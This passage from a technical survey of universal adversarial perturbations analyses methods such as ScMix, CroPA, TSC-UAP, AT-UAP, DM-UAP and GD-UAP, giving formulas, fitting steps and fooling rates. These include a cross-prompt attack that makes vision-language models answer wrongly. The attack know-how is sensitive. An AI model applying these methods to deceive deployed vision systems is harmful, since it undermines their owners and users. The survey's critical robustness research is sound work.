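| None | 71.27% | 43.49% |
| Scale-invariant (several sizes of each image) | 68.38% | 39.11% |
| Self-mixing only | 73.85% | 42.20% |
| Admix (blends in other photographs) | 75.56% | 44.14% |
| ScMix | 78.55% | 45.14% |

Both methods that blend in other photographs beat the variant without augmentation on both models. Self-mixing alone helped on one model and hurt slightly on the other, and showing images at several sizes hurt on both. These results fit the distinction between views and content, although the differences on ViT-B/32 are small.

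Augmented images can also make a perturbation more dependent on the surrogate model. When Zhang, Huang and Bai added ScMix to a plain version of the attack, the success rate on CLIP with ResNet50 rose from 66.73% to 72.21%. On ALBEF, a model trained with different objectives, it fell from 25.93% to 24.65%. They suggest that more inputs let the perturbation overfit the surrogate, which matters less for models trained the same way. The full ETU therefore pairs the mixed images with enlarged crops of the perturbation, and it reached 32.43% on ALBEF.

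None of these experiments reduced the number of images, so they do not measure how many photographs ScMix can replace. ETU used each collection's test set for both fitting and testing, so its Flickr30K results do not come from unseen images. The MSCOCO results above avoid that problem.

### Does mixing help on unseen images?

*Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a reproduction study, tested this more directly. CroPA, short for Cross-Prompt Attack, perturbs one image so that a vision-language model gives a wrong answer whatever question accompanies it. Its creators, Luo and colleagues, suggested that computing the perturbation over several images would make it work on others too. The reproduction study fitted one shared perturbation to a limited set of images, with a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, and tested it on images outside that set.

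The experiment compared the attack without mixing, with ScMix (η fixed at 0.5), and with CutMix. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, so each pixel comes from only one of the two. An attack counted as successful if it changed the model's answer.

| Task | No mixing | ScMix | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 35.00% | 65.60% | 45.20% |
| Questions about the particular image | 49.20% | 71.60% | 72.40% |
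| Classification | 40.00% | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Captioning | 50.00% | 95.00% | 55.00% |
| Average | 43.55% | 70.55% | 55.65% |

Mixing improved the perturbation considerably, whereas fitting to several images alone was not enough to make it reliable. The size of the improvement is less certain. Mittal and colleagues report each method's best result over all iterations, which favours methods whose results fluctuate. Every classification and captioning figure is a multiple of five points, so these tests may have used few cases. In captioning, a harmless rewording could count as a success, so the rise from 50% to 95% is hard to interpret.

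The study is also inconsistent about why mixing works. It first explains why CutMix should transfer better than ScMix, then later explains why ScMix did better. ScMix did do better on average, but CutMix was slightly ahead on questions about the particular image. It seems safer to accept that mixing helps than either explanation of why.

### Tiling: fitting fewer values

Cropping and mixing produce more training images from the few available, whereas tiling reduces how much of the perturbation has to be learned from them. Huang and colleagues noticed that a perturbation fitted to ResNet50 resembled coral in its corners but had no clear pattern in its centre. The network classified the perturbation itself as "coral". Pasting the top-left quarter over the centre raised the fooling rate from 80.3% to 81.1%, and filling the centre with four copies of a piece one-sixteenth the size of the perturbation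 raised it to 84.3%.

Their method, TSC-UAP, builds in the repetition from the start. It fits a small tile v and repeats it α times in each direction:

δ = tile(v, α), with no entry of v larger than ε.

An ordinary perturbation for a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values. With α = 8, the tile measures 28 by 28 pixels and has 2,352 values, one sixty-fourth as many. The loss and the images stay the same.

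Each value in the tile appears at 64 places in the picture, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients at those places. One copy may lie over the dog's ear and another over the sofa. Details that matter at only one place tend to cancel in the sum, much as they do over many shifted crops, but tiling needs only one pass through the network. Repetition weakens the attack little if a pattern works in many positions, and Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations keep some of their effect when shifted.

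The copies also reinforce one another. For α = 2, Huang and colleagues kept one of the four copies and removed the rest. On ResNet50, the single copies changed between 18.53% and 23.28% of labels, while all four together changed 87.22%.

With 1,000 images, tiling raised the fooling rate on all four networks tested, including from 80.30% to 92.73% on ResNet50 and from 66.05% to 85.18% on DenseNet121, both with α = 8. The effect was larger with smaller image sets. The next table gives results for ResNet50 on the ImageNet validation set.

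| Images used for fitting | No tiling | α = 8 | α = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.85% | 23.83% | 31.60% |
| 10 (one class) | 21.44% | 28.82% | 56.18% |
| 10 (ten classes) | 22.03% | 71.72% | 43.03% |
| 100 (one class) | 22.90% | 87.71% | 46.48% |
| 100 (ten classes) | 25.77% | 87.78% | 44.28% |
| 100 (100 classes) | 23.21% | 80.01% | 44.28% |
| 1,000 (one class) | 78.98% | 93.36% | 52.11% |
| 1,000 (1,000 classes) | 80.30% | 92.73% | 53.96% |

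With one image from each of ten classes, tiling raised the fooling rate from 22.03% to 71.72%. For comparison, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that about 2,000 images are enough for the original method to fool a network at least half the time.

The columns also show that fitting fewer values reduces the data needed but limits how strong the pattern can be. At α = 32, the tile is 7 by 7 pixels and has only 147 values. Ten images of one class gave 56.18%, and no larger set did better. With the larger tile at α = 8, results kept improving up to 1,000 images.

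Part of tiling's gain with few images probably comes from faster fitting. Huang and colleagues normally used batches of 100 images and twenty passes through the data. If they kept those settings here, 1,000 images gave 200 updates, while 100 or fewer gave only twenty. Without tiling, the fooling rate hardly changed between one image and 100, then jumped to about 80% with 1,000, which would fit a tenfold increase in updates. The labelled method of Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) reached 87% without tiling, using ten photographs and 1,000 updates, though on VGG16, which may be easier to fool. A fair test would run the method with and without tiling for enough updates to converge in both cases.

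The attacker also has to choose α. With ten images from ten classes, the fooling rate was 41.80% for α = 4, 71.72% for α = 8 and 37.56% for α = 16. On ViT-B/16, a transformer, 1,000 images gave 21.43% without tiling, 76.78% with α = 2, 42.63% with α = 4 and 37.21% with α = 8. An attacker who can't measure success on target-domain images would have to guess, and following Huang and colleagues' general advice to set α around 8 would have worked poorly on the transformer.

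### Many images of one class or a few of many

In the table, using images from more classes doesn't consistently improve results. With ten images and α = 8, ten classes did far better than one (71.72% versus 28.82%), but at α = 32 one class did better. With 100 images and α = 8, one class matched ten classes and beat 100. With 1,000 images and α = 8, the mix of classes changed the result by about one percentage point.

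Some of these differences are probably due to chance. At α = 2, 100 images gave 28.24% with one class, 70.56% with ten classes and 26.45% with 100 classes, and variety would not explain why only ten classes worked. The results for 1,000 images are steadier and agree with other evidence. Park and colleagues repeated their learning test with perturbations fitted to a single class, such as dogs, or a single subclass, such as terriers. The new network's accuracy was 23.9% for the class and 27.1% for the subclass, close to the 23.2% for images of all classes. An attacker with 100 photographs of one kind of object may therefore do nearly as well as one with a varied collection.

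### A single reference image

Huang and colleagues attacked ResNet50 using one ImageNet photograph and got a fooling rate of 19.85% without tiling. Smaller tiles raised the rate, up to 31.60% with the 7-by-7 tile. Random noise changes about 9% of labels on the related ResNet152, so one photograph appears to work better than noise, but most predictions stay the same.

The experiments with a single photograph did not add crops, flips or rotations, and the ETU and CroPA experiments fitted their perturbations to collections of images, so the benefit of augmenting one photograph is still untested. The 7-by-7 tile gives some indication, because it repeats 1,024 times across the picture and already averages over many positions. With the same tile size, ten photographs of one class raised the fooling rate from 31.60% to 56.18%.

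## Slightly perturbing the reference images before fitting

Unlike cropping and mixing, which rearrange what a photograph shows, an attacker with few reference images can also use a method that keeps each scene intact and slightly changes the pixel values in a direction computed from the network. The aim is to make the network harder to fool on these images, so that a perturbation strong enough to fool it on them is also strong enough to work on new ones.

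### AT-UAP

Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example*, introduced a method of this kind called AT-UAP. It places one optimisation inside another:

max_δ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ min_x* L(f(x* + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε₁ and ‖x* − x‖₂ ≤ ε₂.

Here E is the average over images x and their labels y, and ε₁ is the usual budget of 10. The inner part finds x*, the version near each photograph with the lowest loss, where the model is hardest to fool. The outer part finds the δ that raises the loss even on those versions. The radius ε₂ limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes over the whole image, not the change to each pixel.

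In practice the program draws 32 photographs and moves each one in ten small steps. The steps come from an attack on single images, run in reverse so that the score of the correct label goes up:

m ← m + ∇ₓL(x*, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x*, y)‖₂

x* ← clip(x* − (ε₂/10) · m / ‖m‖₂).

The first line scales the current gradient to length 1 and adds it to the directions of the earlier steps. The second moves the image a tenth of the radius against that accumulated direction, which lowers the loss, and "clip" keeps the pixels within their valid range. (The published formula has a second minus sign in the first line, which would raise the loss, contrary to the stated aim.) The program then adds δ to the altered photographs, updates δ with the optimiser Adam, which has built-in momentum, and cuts δ back to the budget. It repeats all this 1,000 times.

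The objective includes δ in the inner minimisation, but the algorithm's image step leaves it out and only makes the clean photograph score higher for its own label. If the starting image, label and radius are fixed, the altered photograph is therefore the same every time, so an attacker could compute it once and store it.

Li and colleagues also add a term that favours similar outputs across the batch. They scale each perturbed image's logits to length 1, make them the columns of a matrix A, and minimise log det(AᵀA). For two images whose logits have cosine similarity c, this equals log(1 − c²), which falls from 0 at c = 0 to −1.66 at c = 0.9. The term made little difference when real images were plentiful, raising the average fooling rate over five networks from 94.35% to 94.88%.

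### Why easy images contribute little

The network stops predicting the original label of some photographs almost as soon as the fitting begins. Whether those photographs still affect δ depends on the loss. SPGD usually uses cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the label's logit is p − 1. Liu and colleagues cap the loss at 9, so an image's gradient becomes zero once p falls below about 0.012%.

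The following numbers are invented to show the effect. Each row describes an image with the current δ already added.

| Image | Probability of its label | Loss | Gradient at the label's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy photograph, unaltered | 0.005% | 9.90, capped at 9 | 0 |
| The same photograph after the image step | 10% | 2.30 | −0.90 |
| A photograph that δ hardly affects | 99.99% | 0.0001 | −0.0001 |

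If 400 of an attacker's 500 photographs are like the one in the first row, only 100 still influence the perturbation. Moving the 400 towards their labels lets them influence it again. The last row shows that the image step can also move a photograph too far under this loss, because a network that is almost certain of a label gives almost no gradient either.

Li and colleagues avoid both problems by using the negative of the label's logit as the loss. Its gradient with respect to that logit is always −1, however easy or hard the image is. Easy images therefore keep contributing to AT-UAP's fitting, so the benefit of altering them must have another cause.

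Li and colleagues explain this step through "non-robust features", patterns that a network uses to recognise a class but that a small change can destroy. A perturbation δ fitted to few images may depend on such patterns. Perturbing the images first strengthens the patterns that support the correct label, so δ has to rely on something more robust to overcome them.

### Does the direction of the change matter?

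If this explanation is right, moving the images towards their labels should work much better than adding random noise of the same size. Li and colleagues made this comparison on real ImageNet images. The AT-UAP column below shows results without the batch-similarity term.

| Network | Images with Gaussian noise | Images moved towards their labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.26% | 96.59% | 0.33 |
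| GoogLeNet | 89.13% | 90.35% | 1.22 |
| VGG16 | 94.49% | 96.94% | 2.45 |
| VGG19 | 95.35% | 97.11% | 1.76 |
| ResNet152 | 90.46% | 90.78% | 0.32 |

The computed direction performed better on every network, but only slightly, and on ResNet152 the difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Li and colleagues also measured dominance as the correlation between the logits of perturbed images and those of the perturbation alone. Perturbing the reference images before fitting raised the average correlation from 0.71 to 0.85 on VGG19, but only from 0.629 to 0.634 on ResNet152.

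These experiments used the ImageNet training set, where there was little overfitting to prevent. The direction of the perturbation may matter more when images are scarce, but Li and colleagues did not test that. Doing so would require a comparison with noise on a few hundred images.

### SGA: steadier gradients from unaltered images

A method that leaves the photographs alone makes a useful comparison. Liu and colleagues argue that SPGD wastes information because it keeps only the sign of each gradient. They give an example with two successive gradients, of which these are four entries:

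(−0.01, 0.10, 0.05, 0.70) and (1.00, 0.02, 0.30, −0.01).

SPGD takes one step for each gradient. In the first entry, a step down for −0.01 cancels a step up for 1.00. The steps also cancel in the last entry, so the two steps add up to (0, 2, 2, 0). Adding the gradients first gives (0.99, 0.12, 0.35, 0.69), and a single step moves all four entries upwards.

Stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA) combines many gradients into each update of δ. For ResNet152, it takes a batch of 250 images and repeatedly draws ten of them at random. It computes a gradient from each draw, adds it to a running total, and uses it to update a temporary copy of δ. After 100 draws, it discards the copy and moves the real δ one step in the direction of the total's sign.

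One large batch would also give a steady gradient, but Liu and colleagues expect it to lead to a sharp peak of the loss, where a small change in the image or the model would undo much of the attack. The small draws add randomness that helps the search leave such peaks. To check that SGA's advantage does not come only from computing more gradients, they ran a version that kept the temporary copy instead of the total. This version computed as many gradients but performed clearly worse.

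SGA avoids sharp peaks only indirectly. AT-UAP slightly alters the images during fitting, so the perturbation has to work on altered versions of the original photographs. The next method also alters the network.

### DM-UAP

Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat the network's weights θ as something that can vary within a small radius, like the images. Their method, DM-UAP, has two minimisations inside the maximisation:

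max_δ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ min_θ′ min_x′ L(f_θ′(x′ + δ), y) ], with ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ρ, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The program looks for a nearby network and nearby images that together make the correct labels as secure as possible, and then fits δ against that pair. In pass t of T through the data, with L standing for the loss above, the order is:

1. Set the radii for this pass, ρₜ = (t/T)ρ and rₜ = (t/T)r.
2. Hold the images still and change the weights, by at most ρₜ, to lower L. Call the result θ*.
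3. Hold θ* still and change the images, by at most rₜ, to lower L. Call the result x*.
4. Hold θ* and x* still, change δ to raise L, and clip δ to the budget.

Zhang and colleagues use the altered weights only to fit δ. They test δ on the original weights, because the attack has to work on the network as its owner trained it.

Changing the weights gives the attacker something like a family of closely related networks from a single network. A perturbation that relies on a quirk of one exact set of weights will lose some of its effect in step 2, and the attacker then has to find a replacement in step 4. The growing radii also add variety, because they give each photograph a different altered version in each pass, whereas AT-UAP's formulas give it the same one throughout.

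Growing the radius also makes the early fitting easier. Li and colleagues did this when they fitted AT-UAP without real images, because a large radius at the start can keep the optimisation from converging. They did not grow the radius when they used real photographs, for which it was small.

Zhang and colleagues varied the order of the two minimisations, the size of the radii and how the radii grow, and chose to change the model first and use increasing radii. The order makes sense, since images altered first would suit a network that the program is about to change. It is harder to say how much each choice contributes, because the paper plots these results without printing the values, and the experiments used ρ = 4, while the default is 1.

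### Results with 500 images

The table gives fooling rates on ResNet152, the network on which a shortage of images hurts SPGD most. All the perturbations were fitted to 500 images and tested on the same network. The last column shows the rates Liu and colleagues had measured for the two older methods.

| Method | What it changes during fitting | Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
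| SPGD | Only δ | 18.87% | 23.44% |
| SGA | Only δ, using summed gradients | 43.01% | 52.12% |
| AT-UAP | δ and the images | 80.49% | – |
| DM-UAP | δ, the images and the weights | 83.92% | – |

The larger gain is from SGA to AT-UAP. Changing the weights adds another 3.4 points, which is small compared with how much the same method's results differ between the two papers. SGA scored nine points lower in the later paper, and SPGD with 500 images reached 41.68% on GoogLeNet in one paper and 55.35% in the other. Chance differences between methods should be smaller within one paper, but a 3.4-point lead on one network is weak evidence by itself.

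Zhang and colleagues fitted and tested perturbations on five networks, and DM-UAP beat AT-UAP by an average of 5.7 points across them. Its average lead was therefore larger on the other networks than on ResNet152, which strengthens the case for DM-UAP.

Its best-known result is an average gain of 12.1 points over SGA with 500 images. This average covers every pairing of five surrogate networks with the same five networks as targets, so 20 of the 25 pairs involve attacks on a network other than the surrogate. When the surrogate and target are the same, the average gain is 14.4 points. More than half of that comes from ResNet152, which has a gain of 40.9 points, and the other four networks average just under 8.

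The whole rise from 18.87% to 80.49% can't be credited to the altered images, because AT-UAP also differs from SPGD in its loss, its batch-similarity term and its use of momentum, which had helped SPGD considerably with 500 images. AT-UAP probably made more updates too. SPGD made about 80, while AT-UAP would have made 1,000 if Zhang and colleagues kept the original settings. The comparison lacks a run of AT-UAP without its image step, on the same 500 photographs and for the same number of updates, which would isolate the effect of altering the images.

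The differences shrink with more data. With 10,000 images, DM-UAP reached 92.90% on ResNet152 and SPGD reached 90.33%. Liu and colleagues report 94.04% for SGA with momentum at that sample size, so altering images and weights mainly helps an attacker who has few images.

### What the extra steps cost

Most of the computation goes into gradients. SPGD computes one gradient per image per pass, so 500 images and twenty passes require 10,000. SGA on ResNet152 uses each image about four times per pass, which brings the total to about 40,000. AT-UAP computes ten gradients to move each image and one more to update δ, so 1,000 updates on batches of 32 require 352,000. Storing the 500 altered images would reduce this to 37,000, with 5,000 used to prepare them and 32,000 to fit δ.

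DM-UAP can't save work that way because its weights and radii keep changing. It also needs gradients for the weights, so it requires full access to the surrogate's parameters and enough memory to hold a modified copy.

### Are the altered images imperceptible?

DM-UAP's default image radius is 32, and what that means depends on the scale of the pixel values. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour picture, a radius of 32 allows each value to change by

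32 / √150,528 ≈ 0.082.

If pixels run from 0 to 255, this is less than a tenth of one brightness level and would disappear when the image is saved. If they run from 0 to 1, it is about 21 levels out of 255. Zhang and colleagues write the budget for δ as 10/255, which implies the 0 to 1 scale.

So the images may change by about 21 levels per value in the last pass, compared with about one in the first. The last-pass figure is twice the limit on the universal perturbation. It is a root-mean-square average, so some values can change more if others change less. The paper does not show that people would fail to notice these changes, and "slightly perturbed" fairly describes only the early passes.

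The scale is less clear for AT-UAP, whose radius with real photographs is 4. Li and colleagues describe pixel values as running from 0 to 255, and on that scale the average change would be only 0.01 of a level. Their learning rate suggests a scale from 0 to 1 instead. Adam typically changes each value by about the learning rate per update, here 0.005, so on the larger scale 1,000 updates could move δ by only about 5, half its budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, δ would reach its budget of 0.039 in about eight updates. The radius of 4 would then correspond to an average change of 2.6 levels out of 255, which would be hard to see. The noise in their comparison would also be very faint, so the small differences in that table would be close to those between altered and unaltered photographs.

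The changes to the reference photographs don't have to be invisible, because those photographs stay on the attacker's computer and a victim sees only new pictures with δ added. The size of the changes matters because it limits how much variety they can add to the fitting.

### What small changes cannot supply

Even a radius of 32 is small compared with the distance between unrelated photographs. If two of them differ by a root mean square of 60 levels per value, they are about 91 apart on the scale where DM-UAP's radius is 32. Starting from a photograph of a dog on a sofa, the program can strengthen or weaken the fur's texture and other details that affect the network's output, but it won't produce a different scene or the same dog seen from behind.

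Changing the reference images is also limited because the direction of each change comes from the network's response to a picture the attacker already has. The change can exaggerate evidence for the label "dog", but it adds no information about which backgrounds, lighting or camera angles are common in the target domain. If all the reference images are daytime photographs, the altered versions will be too.

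In *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bound the gap between an attack's loss on the images used for fitting and its loss on unseen images. The bound depends on how much the perturbation δ would change if the attacker replaced one fitting image with another from the same domain. Slightly altering the fitting images can make δ less sensitive to a photograph's exact pixels, but replacing a photograph changes the whole scene, which is a different kind of variety.

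DM-UAP's own results suggest that real images may still help. On ResNet152, the method did nine points better with 10,000 photographs than with 500. Some of that gain may come from extra updates, but the rest would have to come from the additional photographs.

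## Fitting to noise by driving up the network's internal activations

Without photographs from the target domain, an attacker cannot crop, mix or alter them, or use the losses described so far, which require an image and the label or logits that the network gives it. The earliest data-free methods therefore ignored the network's output and tried to disturb its internal activations.

### Activations

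A convolutional layer passes a set of small filters over its input. Each filter computes a number at every position, which is high where the input resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. Most of the networks in these experiments then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results, called the layer's activations, are the next layer's input.

In a photograph of a teapot, filters for curved edges might respond strongly around the handle and hardly at all over the tablecloth. If a perturbation makes them respond everywhere, their output no longer indicates where the handle is. The next layer combines the false responses into false shapes, and the error grows from layer to layer. Mopuri and colleagues found that the relative change in VGG-16's activations rose steadily with depth.

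Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, built the first universal perturbations on this idea. They gave the network the perturbation by itself, with no image behind it, and minimised

−log ∏ᵢ mᵢ(δ) = −Σᵢ log mᵢ(δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10,

where mᵢ(δ) is the average activation in convolutional layer i. The successor method, GD-UAP (2018), replaces the average with the norm, the square root of the sum of squares:

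−Σᵢ log ‖hᵢ(δ)‖₂,

where hᵢ(δ) lists all the activations in layer i. An average rewards an increase in any active unit equally, while a norm gives more weight to units that are already strongly active. When Mopuri and colleagues compared the two on real images with the same optimiser, the norm did better on all three networks, by 3.2 points on average.

Both losses multiply the layers' norms because a product gave stronger perturbations than a sum. Suppose one layer has a norm of 100 and another a norm of 1. If the loss added the norms, a 10% rise in the first would count ten times as much as doubling the second, and the optimiser would do little to increase the second. When the loss uses the log of the product, the 10% rise is worth 0.10 and the doubling 0.69. The log also turns the product into a sum, which avoids multiplying many numbers close to zero.

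In 2017 Fast Feature Fool changed about 81% of labels on the shallow networks VGG-F and CaffeNet, but only 56.44% on GoogLeNet, 47.10% on VGG-16 and 43.62% on VGG-19. It took about two minutes on GoogLeNet, compared with nearly four hours for the original procedure with 10,000 images. When Mopuri and Garg started from the finished VGG-F perturbation instead of random values, the rate rose by a little over two percentage points on each of the three deeper networks.

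### GD-UAP step by step

1. Fill δ with random values between −10 and 10.
2. Feed δ to the network and compute the loss over the convolutional layers. In GoogLeNet and ResNet, which group their layers into blocks, use only the last layer of each block and any convolutional layers outside the blocks.
3. Change δ by one step of the optimiser Adam.
4. Clip δ to the budget.
5. Compute the share of values in δ that have reached the limit of ±10. If that share has risen by less than 0.001 percentage points since the last step, halve every value in δ.
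6. Every 200 or 400 steps, measure the fooling rate on 1,000 unrelated photographs. Stop when it no longer improves, and keep the best recent δ.

Step 5 is the saturation check. When a value has reached 10 and its gradient still points upwards, clipping undoes every further step. Halving δ preserves its pattern and gives each value room to move again. Fast Feature Fool halved δ every 300 steps, regardless of how many values had reached the limit. Mopuri and colleagues considered this harmful late in the fitting, when the values may need more than 300 steps to return to the limit.

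The photographs in step 6 came from Pascal VOC when the target was an ImageNet classifier. (The printed algorithm reverses the stopping condition, so the loop continues only while the fooling rate is worse than all the recent ones.) Fast Feature Fool also used 1,000 held-out images to choose which perturbation to save, but the paper doesn't give their source. If they came from ImageNet, the method was less independent of target data than its description suggests.

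### The range prior

With no image behind it, δ gives the network an input between −10 and 10, whereas a photograph's values run from 0 to 255. A perturbation that produces strong activations by itself may have much less effect on top of a signal more than ten times as large. GD-UAP's range prior addresses this by adding δ to noise with the same mean and range as real images:

−Σ_d log ∏ᵢ ‖hᵢ(d + δ)‖₂, with d drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

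The noise distribution has the mean of the training images and a spread that puts 99.9% of values between 0 and 255. For a mean in the middle of that range, the standard deviation is nearly 39. The program draws one noise image twice the size of a photograph and takes random crops from it, blurring or rotating some. An attacker can often get the training mean without any images, because the preprocessing that comes with a published network usually includes it.

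The table gives the 2018 fooling rates on ImageNet. The last column uses training images instead of noise, with the same loss.

| Network | Random perturbation | No prior | Range prior | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.90% | 84.88% | 87.02% | 91.54% |
| VGG-F | 12.62% | 85.96% | 91.81% | 92.64% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.29% | 58.62% | 71.44% | 83.54% |
| VGG-16 | 8.62% | 45.47% | 63.08% | 77.77% |
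| VGG-19 | 8.40% | 40.68% | 64.67% | 75.51% |
| ResNet-152 | 8.99% | 29.78% | 37.30% | 66.68% |
| Average | 10.3% | 57.6% | 69.2% | 81.3% |

The range prior added 11.7 points on average, so an attacker without images is held back partly by not knowing their brightness and contrast. Real images added another 12.1 points on average and 29.4 on ResNet-152, where the noise had helped little. Without any prior, GD-UAP did slightly worse than Fast Feature Fool on VGG-16 and VGG-19, so the norm and the saturation check alone did not improve the attack on every network.

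Mopuri and colleagues also ran the original universal-perturbation procedure on this noise. On GoogLeNet it reached 10.56%, no better than a random perturbation. They took this as evidence that methods built to flip labels need real data. But Cosine-UAP later reached 48.7% on GoogLeNet with Gaussian noise, so the original procedure must account for much of the failure.

### Segmentation and depth estimation

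Because the loss doesn't refer to classes, it also works on networks that don't give a picture a single label. To compare results across tasks, Mopuri and colleagues defined a generalised fooling rate:

GFR(M) = (R − M(ŷ_δ, ŷ)) / R.

M is any measure of performance with a maximum of R, ŷ is the network's output for the clean image, and ŷ_δ is its output for the perturbed one. When M is top-1 accuracy in image classification, this is the ordinary fooling rate.

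A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. Its performance is usually measured as the overlap between the predicted and correct regions, divided by their combined area and averaged over the classes. On FCN-Alex, which is based on AlexNet, a perturbation fitted with the range prior cut this score from 46.21 to 10.37. On a much deeper network based on ResNet-101, the score fell from 74.94 to 58.66. Random perturbations lowered no network's score by more than about 1.5 points.

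Noise sometimes worked better than real images here. About 65% of the pixels in the training photographs belong to the class "background", so fitting a perturbation to them mostly trains it to disturb the background. On DL-VGG, another segmentation network, the generalised fooling rate was 58.96% with noise but 44.82% with all the training photographs. It rose to 66.68% with 2,833 photographs chosen because background filled less than half of each. An attacker whose reference images are similarly unbalanced might therefore do better using noise.

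The depth-estimation tests used Monodepth, a network that predicts the distance to every point in a street scene from a single picture. The ResNet-50 version placed 82.9% of pixels within a set tolerance of the true depth. This fell to 68.8% under a perturbation fitted without a prior and to 46.0% with the range prior. Always predicting the training-set average would have scored 63.8%. A perturbation fitted with real images left more pixels within the tolerance than the range prior did, 70.8%, but caused larger errors. It raised the squared relative error from 1.1 to 10.3, compared with 3.3 for the range prior, and the network often missed nearby objects completely.

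### PD-UA: more active filters and a better start

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Prior Driven Uncertainty Approximation*, changed both the loss and the starting pattern. Their method, PD-UA, aims to maximise the network's uncertainty. In statistics that would normally mean how much the predictions vary, but here it means how many of the network's neurons are active, so the method is closer to GD-UAP than its name suggests. Its main loss is

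−Σᵢ Σⱼ log ‖hᵢⱼ(δ)‖₂,

where hᵢⱼ contains the responses of filter j in layer i. GD-UAP takes one log per layer, whereas PD-UA takes one per filter, so activating a quiet filter counts for more than strengthening a busy one. The program averages the loss over ten passes through the network and leaves out a random tenth of the filters each time, a technique known as Monte Carlo dropout. Many filters respond to much the same thing, and dropping some at random is meant to stop these duplicates from steering the search.

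The starting pattern is a texture of repeated circles. Earlier research found that classifiers trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, so Liu and colleagues expected a regular texture to activate more filters than random noise. An extra term in the loss keeps δ's texture close to that of the starting pattern by comparing which filters respond in the same places. The method also emphasises the coarse part of each gradient. On VGG-16 this gave 53.09%, compared with 49.66% when they emphasised fine detail.

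Their ablation separates the two main changes. None of these perturbations used the range prior.

| Network | Texture, no fitting | GD-UAP | New loss only | Texture only | Both (PD-UA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 46.40% | 85.96% | 87.75% | 86.53% | 90.10% |
| GoogLeNet | 40.66% | 51.61% | 61.41% | 58.37% | 67.12% |
| VGG-16 | 43.69% | 45.47% | 48.46% | 51.63% | 53.09% |
| VGG-19 | 43.56% | 40.68% | 41.66% | 46.83% | 48.95% |
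| ResNet-50 | 22.96% | 35.59% | 38.87% | 63.71% | 65.84% |
| ResNet-152 | 24.12% | 28.87% | 32.87% | 50.35% | 53.51% |

Adding the texture to GD-UAP raised the fooling rate by 11.5 points on average, compared with 3.8 for adding the uncertainty loss. Most of the texture's benefit came on the two ResNets. The first column raises doubts about activation-based fitting in general. GD-UAP beat an unfitted pattern of circles by less than two points on VGG-16 and did worse than the pattern on VGG-19.

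The choice of texture also affects the fooling rate. On ResNet-50, the rate ranged from 45.8% to 65.8% across eight patterns of circles, lines, squares and other shapes. An attacker would need a way to find out which pattern works best. Liu and colleagues evaluated their perturbations on the ImageNet validation set, so if they also used it to choose the circles, PD-UA's results depend partly on target images.

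The texture's benefit also does not simply add to the range prior's. Using both raised PD-UA's fooling rate on VGG-16 from 53.09% to 70.69% but lowered it on ResNet-152 from 53.51% to 46.39%.

### TRM-UAP: early layers and negative values

GD-UAP measures activations after ReLU, where every negative response has become zero. The gradient through such a zero is also zero, so a silent unit gets no direct push from its own layer's term in the loss. Liu, Feng and colleagues, in *TRM-UAP* (2023), therefore worked with the values before ReLU. They split the output of layer i into its positive part Cᵢ⁺ and its negative part Cᵢ⁻, and maximised

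Σᵢ₌₁ᵖ log ‖Cᵢ⁺(x + δ)‖₂ − α Σᵢ₌₁^q log ‖Cᵢ⁻(x + δ)‖₂.

Here x is an artificial image, α sets the weight of the negative part, and p and q are the last layers included in the two sums. Apart from the constant α, the formula is the log of a ratio of positive to negative responses. Shrinking the negative part can push a value of −0.1 just above zero, after which any further rise counts towards the first sum. The gradient of the norm is largest for the most negative values, so a value just below zero gets only a small push, but that is enough. With α = 0 and p set to the last convolutional layer, the formula reduces to GD-UAP's.

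The "truncation" in the method's name refers to stopping the sums at p and q. Early layers respond to edges, colours and simple textures, which most image networks detect in similar ways, while later layers respond to more specific features. In theory, a perturbation that disturbs the early layers should be stronger and transfer better to other networks. The cutoff varies widely between networks. On ResNet152, the positive sum uses the first 30% of the convolutional layers and the negative sum the first 20%, but on AlexNet the positive sum uses all of them.

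The artificial images are Gaussian noise and jigsaw patterns. The noise starts with little variation and the jigsaws with few blocks, and both gradually become more complex as the fitting goes on. Liu and colleagues chose this order because the fitting has trouble converging when it starts with complex images.

Removing the negative term while keeping the same positive layers lowered the fooling rate by roughly 8 to 18 points on ResNet152 and GoogLeNet. Across the values of p and q tested, using all the layers was never the best setting. These results support truncation as a way to attack the surrogate, but they don't establish that it helps the perturbation transfer to other networks, because each perturbation was tested only on the network used to fit it. The easy-to-hard order was not tested separately.

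Another experiment compared a perturbation fitted on the first 80% of VGG16's layers with one fitted on the last 20%. The network labelled the first perturbation "theater curtain" when shown it alone, and this was also the most common label for photographs with the perturbation added. It labelled the second "obelisk" when shown it alone, but "brass" was the most common label for photographs with it added. Liu and colleagues think the first perturbation imposed its own label on the photographs because it used the early layers, but it also used four times as many layers, which could explain some of the difference.

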